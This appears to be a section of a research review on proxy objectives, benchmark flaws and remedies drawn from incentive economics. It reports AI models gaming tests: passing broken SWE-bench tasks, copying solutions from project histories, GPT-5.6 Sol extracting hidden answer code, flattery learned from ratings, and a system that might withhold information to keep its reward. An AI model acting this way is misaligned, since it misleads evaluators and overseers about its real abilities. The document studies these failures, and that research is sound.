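Eight training runs of a model with 410 million parameters differ only in their random starting conditions, so comparing their answers measures how much results vary by chance.

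The audit found that few items relate to work where people would welcome AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. Only 6 per cent of the links between items and work fall in this category when the question is about automation, while 27 to 29 per cent fall where workers want little or no AI.

Mathematics items score lower than general-knowledge items on both measures of workers' wishes. In a sample of 317 items, mathematics scores lower at almost every point in the distribution. Each of the 52 mathematics items also scores below at least one of the 265 general-knowledge items, though this is weaker evidence because there are so many items to compare against.

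Finetuning is the cheapest way to improve 50 per cent of the items, reinforcement learning is cheapest for 35 per cent, and pretraining is cheapest for 14 per cent. The typical cost of improving an item is 29 times as high where pretraining is cheapest as where finetuning is.

Scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge vary more between training runs than scores on the other benchmarks. Many of HellaSwag's wrong answers were designed to fool weak models, so a small change in training can change which answer a model chooses.

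The results about social value depend on consulting only workers. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out consumers, students, scientists and the effects on safety. A student or scientist might value mathematics items far more. Workers' answers about human involvement are also ambiguous, because workers who want an AI assistant and workers who want no AI at all could both ask for people to stay involved. Replacing Claude with another language model changed the ranking of items considerably, with correlations of 0.67 for automation and 0.50 for assistance. However, two human annotators who labelled 28 items also found that general knowledge did better than mathematics.

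The cost estimates are weaker. The finetuning examples were all mathematics problems, so the estimates are little guide to what a laboratory would pay to improve performance in other subjects with suitable data. One HellaSwag item about dog tricks is estimated to take $385 of finetuning to improve. It ranks 1,489 out of about 14,900 for ease of improvement, with a confidence interval from 194 to 13,373. The finetuning and pretraining prices are also not directly comparable, because the finetuning price covers writing the examples but not the computing, while the pretraining price covers only the computing.

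Haupt and colleagues suggest that equal weights steer laboratories towards items that finetuning can improve cheaply, and that better weights would reduce this distortion. For items that do not interact, their formula implies the opposite, because it gives less weight to an item that is expensive to improve, as in the example where the weight fell from 0.8 to 0.5. If the laboratory does not mind risk, r is zero and the best weights are w, however much the costs differ. Improving cheap items first may be a good use of the laboratory's money rather than a distortion.

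Part of the difference in noise comes from the small model's weakness. It answered a typical MMLU item correctly in 16 per cent of its attempts, and results on an item that a model nearly always gets wrong cannot vary much between runs. After adjustment for this, HellaSwag was still about three times as noisy as MMLU. Nobody knows whether the same holds for the far larger models that benchmarks now rank, because no public set of repeated training runs exists at that scale.

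The audit does not set r or calculate v, so it does not produce a new ranking of models. It also has no data on how laboratories respond to benchmarks; their responses are assumed in the model. This assumption affects how items should be weighted. In an extension with two competing laboratories, it can be better to give noisy items extra weight if the prize for first place is large enough, because noise discourages the laboratories from spending too much to win.

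The model also assigns value to the item scores themselves, so if a laboratory raises a score by training on the answers, the formula counts the gain as if the language model had acquired the skill.

### Faults in two coding benchmarks

Even a carefully built benchmark can contain many faulty items. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads the description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version.

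OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent, or about 82 problems, which is 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

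OpenAI selected problems that its model often failed, so the audit was likely to find tests that are too strict. It could not show how many of the other 362 problems have tests that are too lenient.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it referred to a feature that the tests required but the description did not. That feature appeared in the project's later release notes.

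This is good evidence that a higher score can reflect memory as well as skill, though OpenAI does not estimate how much memory contributed. The evidence does not show that any laboratory set out to cheat, because the projects are public and many developers train on public code.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 longer tasks. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents examined these tasks under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4 per cent of the public tasks. Engineers who reviewed the same 286 tasks judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

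The best models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A score of 80.3 per cent means passing 587 tasks, but only 482 tasks were not on the engineers' list of broken ones, so the best model must have passed at least 105 that were. Some of these had tests that accepted incomplete work. For about 69 tasks, the engineers named this problem more often than any other. For the others, the model may have guessed or remembered what an unfair test required, or the engineers may have judged the task too harshly.

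The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. As in METR's examples, the models found answers that the test's designers had left accessible.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. But the second audit contradicted the company's own advice, and both audits described specific faults that other engineers can check. The audits are therefore fairly strong evidence that widely used measures can be poor. They do not show that developers neglected other work to raise their scores. Showing that would require records of how laboratories divided their spending before and after a benchmark became important.

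### Tasks that a program can check

Automatic tests are easy to run thousands of times, which makes them useful both for ranking models and for training them with reinforcement learning. The multitask model would predict faster progress on work that such tests can score than on work that needs judgement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this kind of scoring also biases benchmarks towards tasks that are more clear-cut than real work. He cites data from OpenAI and Google suggesting that the tasks AI can handle inside those companies are shorter than benchmark trends would predict.

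In a November 2026 METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Models continued to improve quickly on some tasks but remained weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

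These results fit the prediction, but they do not show that training on checkable tasks made models worse at judgement, or even slowed their progress at it. Judgement may be harder to learn, and skill at coding may help with it to some extent. As in the Kenyan schools, a narrow improvement is not evidence of a loss elsewhere. A better test would be to train two copies of a model with the same total computing power, give one of them more checkable tasks, and have people grade both on open-ended work.

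The same bias affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes another METR report from November, based on internal data from Anthropic. On the company's own index of benchmarks, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

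## What the evidence implies for designing objectives

A designer who knows that a proxy is incomplete can optimise it less, change what it covers, or rely partly on something other than a measure. Each remedy addresses only some faults. The evidence for these remedies ranges from randomised experiments to conjecture.

### Optimising the proxy less

An employer can weaken an incentive by cutting the bonus. A designer can do the same by stopping training early, penalising the system for departing from a reference model (usually the model as it was before this stage of training), or limiting how much the system may change. All three methods work when early gains in the proxy mostly reflect real improvement and the losses come later, as they did for the reward models that Gao and colleagues overoptimised.

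The designer has to know when to stop optimizing but can't tell from the proxy alone, because it keeps rising after utility has started to fall. In the four-attribute social media feed example, stopping when revenue and engagement quality each reached 5 would be too early, and waiting until they reached 7 would lose the whole gain. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule avoids the decline, but only if the designer has a reliable limit on how far the proxy diverges from the true reward.

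Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an ideal limit on change kept every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy matched the designer's utility on the other attributes, every gain in the proxy would be an equal gain in utility. In the feed, diversity and well-being would stay at 4 while the other two attributes rose to 5.83, so the system would stop at the peak utility of 19.7 without anyone having to decide when to stop it. Such a limit is difficult to build because the system must leave alone things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the overall state of the world instead, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

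None of these methods corrects a target that is wrong from the start. Hospital software that ranks patients by predicted cost would still rank them by cost even if its training stopped early. Kasy goes further and suggests that in many settings people may need to not deploy powerful optimisers of measurable objectives at all.

### Leaving out a measurable term

When a quality has no usable measure, it may be better not to reward a measurable quality that competes with it. Suppose a self-driving car has already learned from human drivers to make room for others, and each minute it saves is worth 1 but reduces this courtesy by 0.6 units. If a unit of courtesy is worth 1, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for an unmeasured task, ignoring risk, gives a reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 per minute saved. If a unit is worth 2, the formula gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the designer should leave speed out of the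 objective. Leaving it out protects courtesy only if the car has already learned it.

This remedy makes journeys slower. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommend it for some AI systems and conclude more broadly that designers may not be able to improve the parts of a task separately. Field experiments on people support the mechanism but not a general rule. A bonus for quantity in Chinese factories increased defects, whereas a bonus for mathematics and language in Indian schools coincided with better results in science. If an Indian school had left mathematics out of its bonus to protect science, it might have lost gains in both subjects.

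### Adding measures

Adding a measure to an objective helps if it rewards something valuable that the existing measures miss. It can also reward new ways of gaming the objective, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on the measure's weight.

Suppose a school values each unit of basic skills and of discussion at 1, and work on one does not make the other harder. If the school tests only basic skills, the best bonus secures half of the possible gain. The school then adds a test of discussion, but teachers can also raise that score through coaching that teaches nothing and raises it twice as fast as teaching discussion does. In the table, the bonus rate on the first test stays at 1, and the costs are those in Gibbons's distortion model.

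| Bonus rate on the second test | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 1 | −100% |

A bonus rate of 1 would be right if nobody could coach, but in this example it leaves the school worse off than paying no bonuses. If only coaching raised scores on the second test, the best bonus rate for that test would be zero. Before adding a measure, a designer should therefore ask which new actions would raise it and how much effort they would take.

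In theory, using more measures can help, since Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that two gameable marks can together encourage study. The strongest practical evidence comes from the hospital software, where a target that combined health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84 per cent. OpenAI's experience is evidence against adding measures, since the reward signal it added from users' ratings may have helped to make GPT-4o flatter people. Even with good measures, the designer must choose their weights, a problem that Haupt and colleagues tried to solve for benchmarks.

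### Revising the proxy as results come in

Designers can also plan to replace a proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then stops the system, keeps the proxy or supplies a new one. Without further assumptions, the safest choice is to stop the system immediately. In the worst case, the system could destroy a great deal of an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before the first check.

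A proxy objective gives better results if the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy. In that case, the designer should reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those that add the most utility per unit of resources. As long as the system stays close to its starting point, a gain in the proxy raises utility. The designer must check again before the system moves too far, so a system that changes the world twice as fast needs checks twice as often.

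In the feed, an attribute's sensitivity is one divided by twice its level. When revenue and engagement quality reach 5.83, each has a sensitivity of 0.086, while diversity and well-being, still at 4, each have a sensitivity of 0.125. The designer should therefore switch to rewarding diversity and well-being. If the system raises them equally, utility reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. If nobody checks again, the system keeps raising them until revenue and engagement quality are at zero and utility is 14.1.

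Combining updates with a limit on change removes this danger. At each step, the designer rewards the most and least sensitive attributes while the system keeps the rest constant. Pairing revenue with well-being brings both to 5, and then pairing engagement quality with diversity brings those two to 5 as well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best feasible state if utility shows no increasing returns and the resource constraint meets a similar condition.

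These results make the generous assumption that the designer can reward any attribute, including well-being, and is limited only in how many a proxy can include at once. They also assume the designer knows the sensitivity of every attribute. Revision therefore helps a designer who can measure every attribute but not all at once, and does much less for one who has no measure of well-being.

Harm may also take a year to appear, and a team can't revise the proxy in response until it does. Even then, refitting the proxy to new data isn't enough. Frankel and Kartik showed that when people can game a scoring rule, a designer who repeatedly re-estimates it settles on a weight that is too high.

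Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee also fails if the system hinders the change, for instance by withholding information to preserve its original reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this possibility for more advanced AI.

### Keeping measures secret or random

A rule is harder to game when people do not know what it rewards. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an agent who has two tasks and is the only one who knows which is easier. If the employer announces the pay for each task, the agent concentrates on the easier one. If the employer keeps the agent unsure which task will pay more, a risk-averse agent works on both as insurance.

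Suppose a worker has eight hours and can produce either 1.25 units of task 1 or 1 unit of task 2 per hour. If both tasks pay 1 per unit, the worker spends all eight hours on task 1. Now suppose the employer will toss a coin after the work is finished, then pay 2 per unit for one task and nothing for the other. The average pay per unit is unchanged. But if the worker values income at its average minus r/2 times its variance, with r = 0.1, the best plan is to spend about four hours on each task.

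In the working-paper version of the study, Meyer, Ederer and Holden found that opaque schemes balance effort better than transparent ones but impose more risk for each unit of total effort. In the published version, they identify conditions under which opacity is worth the extra risk and even entirely removes the disadvantage of not knowing which task is easier.

This mechanism does not carry over to a system trained on its average reward. If the designer switches between two rewards at random, the policy with the highest average reward is the same one that would maximize the average of the two. The designer can get the balance more directly by rewarding the lower of the two scores. In the example, the system would then spend 3.6 hours on task 1 and 4.4 on task 2, with equal output on each. Either approach requires a measure of both tasks.

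Keeping a test secret is more useful for checking a system than for training it. Training cannot optimise a system for a test that affects neither the reward nor the developer's choice of version. But a developer who scores 100 versions on a secret test and releases the best is optimising for that test too. The test also has to stay hidden from the system. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that described an expected answer.

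The evidence is better for people. When Björkegren and colleagues showed Kenyans the weights of an ordinary scoring rule, its error rose by 23 per cent. That figure doesn't measure the drawbacks of hiding the weights, which makes gaming harder but also makes it harder to improve honestly or challenge the rule. As Kasy points out, people who know what would have changed a decision can adjust their behaviour to get the job or university place they want.

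### Using judgement alongside the measure

Some work is easy to recognise but hard to specify. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) studied how employers can use subjective evaluation when they can see the output but can't base an enforceable contract on it. A garage that pays mechanics for repairs, as Sears did, could have a manager inspect some of the cars and hold back part of the bonus when a repair was unnecessary.

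No court can verify the manager's opinion, so mechanics must trust the garage to pay what it promised. Suppose the garage promises $100 for honest diagnosis, and breaking the promise would cost it $150 in future profit. It will pay, because it would lose more than it saved by breaking the promise. Now suppose a better sales measure would let the garage still earn $80 of that $150 without relying on anyone's judgement. Breaking the promise would then cost only $70, less than the $100 saved, so the promise is no longer credible. Improving the measure can therefore undermine the judgement-based pay that was supposed to complement it.

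A developer doesn't have this problem, because training a model on people's ratings requires no promise to the model. However, rating takes people's time, and raters disagree. Once a developer trains a reward model on people's judgements and optimises its score, those judgements are no longer separate from measurement and become another proxy.

Human judgement stays more useful as a check if it is kept out of the reward, provided that people act on it instead of mostly following the measure. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its expert testers' doubts. Doctors at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had the final say over many enrolments but corrected little of the software's bias.

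### Choosing an agent that overvalues what is poorly measured

Chaigneau and Sahuguet consider changing the agent instead of the measure. In their model, a manager puts a share a of a firm's resources into one goal, such as profit, and the rest into another, such as reducing pollution. Only the manager knows how productive each use currently is. Without bonuses, the manager would choose a share α, and departing from it reduces the manager's payoff by ½c(a − α)². The firm prefers a share a*, and departing from it reduces the firm's payoff by ½k(a − a*)².

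The firm pays bonuses on a measure of each goal. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the correlations between measured and actual productivity for the two goals. If all the productivities are equally variable, with a standard deviation of 1, the best manager has

α = a* + (ρ₂ − ρ₁)/(3c + k).

When profit has the better measure, the firm should hire someone who would put less into profit than the firm itself would.

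Suppose c and k are 1, a* is 0.5, and the correlations are 0.9 for profit and 0.1 for pollution.

| | Manager who agrees with the firm | Best manager |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred share for profit, α | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Bonus rate on profit | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Bonus rate on pollution | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Average share for profit | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Gain from using bonuses | 0.152 | 0.165 |

The stronger bonus on profit makes the best manager respond more to profit opportunities, and the manager's preference brings the average back to what the firm wants. The gain is about 9 per cent larger than with a manager who agrees with the firm. But the bias has to be the right size, because a manager with a preferred share of 0.1 would produce the same gain as one who agrees with the firm, even after the firm adjusts the bonuses.

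A manager who shares the firm's preferences is best when the manager knows nothing the firm doesn't, when neither measure is related to actual output, when both measures reveal output perfectly, or when a measure reveals exactly how the manager divided the resources.

For a learning system, the nearest equivalent is to choose where training starts. A developer could first train a model on examples that favour candour more than the developer ultimately wants, then optimise it for user approval with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The starting model corresponds to α, and the weight on the penalty corresponds to c. Without the penalty, the second stage could train the candour away, whereas the manager in the theoretical model has a fixed preference.

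This translation is an analogy, since Chaigneau and Sahuguet's theory is about managers. It would also be hard to carry out. The developer would need enough examples of candour to produce the bias, and some way to tell whether it was too strong, because an excessively blunt adviser might serve users no better than a flattering one.

### Combining systems with different rewards

Chaigneau and Sahuguet note that economists have often recommended dividing tasks between agents, so that strong incentives on a well-measured task cannot distort work on a poorly measured one. A developer can do something similar by giving copies of one model different rewards and combining their outputs. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) extend Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to find when this produces anything a single copy could not.

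Suppose a designer wants a system to compile a reading list split equally between complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are for computers) and macroeconomics, but can reward only "computer science" and "economics". A complexity paper adds 1 to the computer science score, and a macroeconomics paper adds 1 to the economics score. A paper on mechanism design, which applies economic theory to the design of rules and markets, adds 0.6 to each. The split list averages 0.5 on each score and a list of mechanism design papers averages 0.6, so no reward that rises with both scores will produce the split list. The designer can instead reward one copy of the system for computer science and another for economics, then merge their lists.

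Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan tried a version of this with GPT-4o-mini, using prompts instead of trained rewards. A language model classified the titles. The merged list was 43 per cent complexity theory and 47 per cent macroeconomics. The closest that any single prompt with the broad topics came was 74 per cent complexity theory and no macroeconomics. However, a single prompt that named the two narrower topics did as well as the merged list, so combining copies made up for a vague instruction that the designer could have corrected instead.

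Keeping only what the copies have in common can remove flaws that the copies do not share. In a second test, the designer wanted papers on blockchains (shared digital ledgers) but few on distributed systems. The overlap between two lists contained 22 per cent distributed-systems papers, compared with 39 per cent for the closest single prompt. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that taking the overlap adds nothing when there are no limits on what the models can produce, however crude the instructions. Merging outputs can still help in that case.

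More generally, they prove that a combination must do at least one of three things to be useful:

- produce an output that no copy could produce alone
- include qualities that some of the copies' outputs lack
- escape a constraint that limits the copies' outputs

These conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. Running several copies also costs more, and the designer still has to choose how to combine their outputs. If every copy's reward omits candour and none of the outputs contains any, adding the outputs together or taking their overlap will not produce it.

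### Rewarding broader results or following social norms

A business owner who cannot specify a manager's job in detail may solve the problem by selling the manager the business, because the manager then keeps the profit from good decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI. A system that tags photographs on a social network could be rewarded partly on the size of the network, advertising revenue, staff retention and bad publicity. When Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, the mistake probably worsened several of these measures, even though nobody had written a penalty for it.

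Broad company results, such as revenue, are less distorted than a count of correct tags, but each tag has only a tiny effect on them. If revenue per user has a standard deviation of $10 and better tagging adds one cent, a conventional experiment would need about 16 million users in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The system also has more ways to raise a broad measure, such as suppressing bad publicity instead of avoiding its causes. Company results leave out harm that never affects the company's business.

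Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal is that systems use social norms to fill gaps in their rewards. In their example, a robot learns to move boxes across a room when nothing is in the way. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot has no reason to avoid it. A person with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase, because the law, the risk of dismissal and the wish to avoid guilt all add unwritten terms to the contract.

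Penalising the robot for any change to its surroundings would protect the vase but could be wrong in other situations. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody may care about the vase, though the patients may care very much if they consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want systems that can work out how a particular community would judge an action in context, rather than systems with a fixed list of values built in.

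They conjecture that any robust solution will need this ability, and they present a research agenda, not a tested method. The robot's estimate of what a community would accept could also be wrong, and training the robot to score well on that estimate would create another proxy. Norms help least where the community disagrees, as people do about what belongs in a political news feed.

### Who chooses the objective

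Every remedy so far takes the intended objective as given. Kasy thinks we should first ask who gets to choose it. He describes a small change in social welfare as Σωᵢ dVᵢ, where dVᵢ is the change in person i's welfare and ωᵢ is the weight society gives it. Suppose a new ranking adds 3 to the welfare of one group of users and subtracts 2 from that of another. Social welfare rises by 1 if both groups have a weight of 1, but falls by 1 if the second group's weight is 2. We cannot determine which weights are right by measuring the changes in welfare more accurately.

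Kasy does not expect companies to choose the weights fairly, because he assumes they mainly pursue profit. He looks to outside pressure, such as strikes, consumer boycotts, taxes, legislation and lawsuits. He also wants the people affected by a system to share control of its objective, and of the data and computing power behind it. Giving each person rights over their own data would not be enough. If some patients sell their records to a health insurer, the insurer can learn which traits predict a disease and raise premiums for everyone with those traits, including people who sold nothing.

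The alternative is to treat better measurement as the main remedy. The hospital software is the best evidence for that view, since most of the disparity disappeared when the manufacturer tested a different target, though the same people controlled the software. Few people would defend spending as the goal of a programme for the sickest patients, so the problem there was mainly measurement. Disputes over feeds or housing vouchers are different because people disagree about the goal itself.

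Kasy's argument that profit-seeking companies will neglect harm to others is persuasive, but it doesn't show that democratic control would produce better objectives. Public bodies also choose poor proxies, and many of Campbell's examples come from public programmes. Voters can decide how much well-being should count in a feed, but someone still has to find a way to measure it.

The table sets out the evidence for each remedy and what that evidence leaves open.

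| Remedy | Main evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop early or penalise change | Experiments by Gao and colleagues and Karwowski and colleagues | When to stop without seeing the true objective |
| Hold omitted attributes constant | Theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | How to protect attributes nobody has listed |
| Leave out a measurable term | Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory; Chinese factory experiment on the shift of effort | Whether it helps a trained system |
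| Add or replace measures | Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory; reanalysis of the hospital software | Whether patients' health improves |
| Revise the proxy | Theorems by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | What to do about attributes with no measure |
| Keep measures secret or random | Theory by Ederer and colleagues; Kenyan phone experiment | Whether secrecy lasts; randomness alone does not help when training maximises average reward |
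| Use judgement as a check | OpenAI's testers noticed a fault; hospital doctors corrected little | When people will overrule a score |
| Choose a biased agent | Theory of managers by Chaigneau and Sahuguet | Whether a trained bias would last |
| Combine systems | Theorems and small prompting tests by Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan | Whether it works with trained rewards |
| Reward broader results | Analogy with ownership by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | How a system can learn from such noisy results |
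| Follow social norms | Conjecture by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | How to build such a system |
| Share control of objectives | Political and economic argument by Kasy | Whether the chosen objectives would be better |
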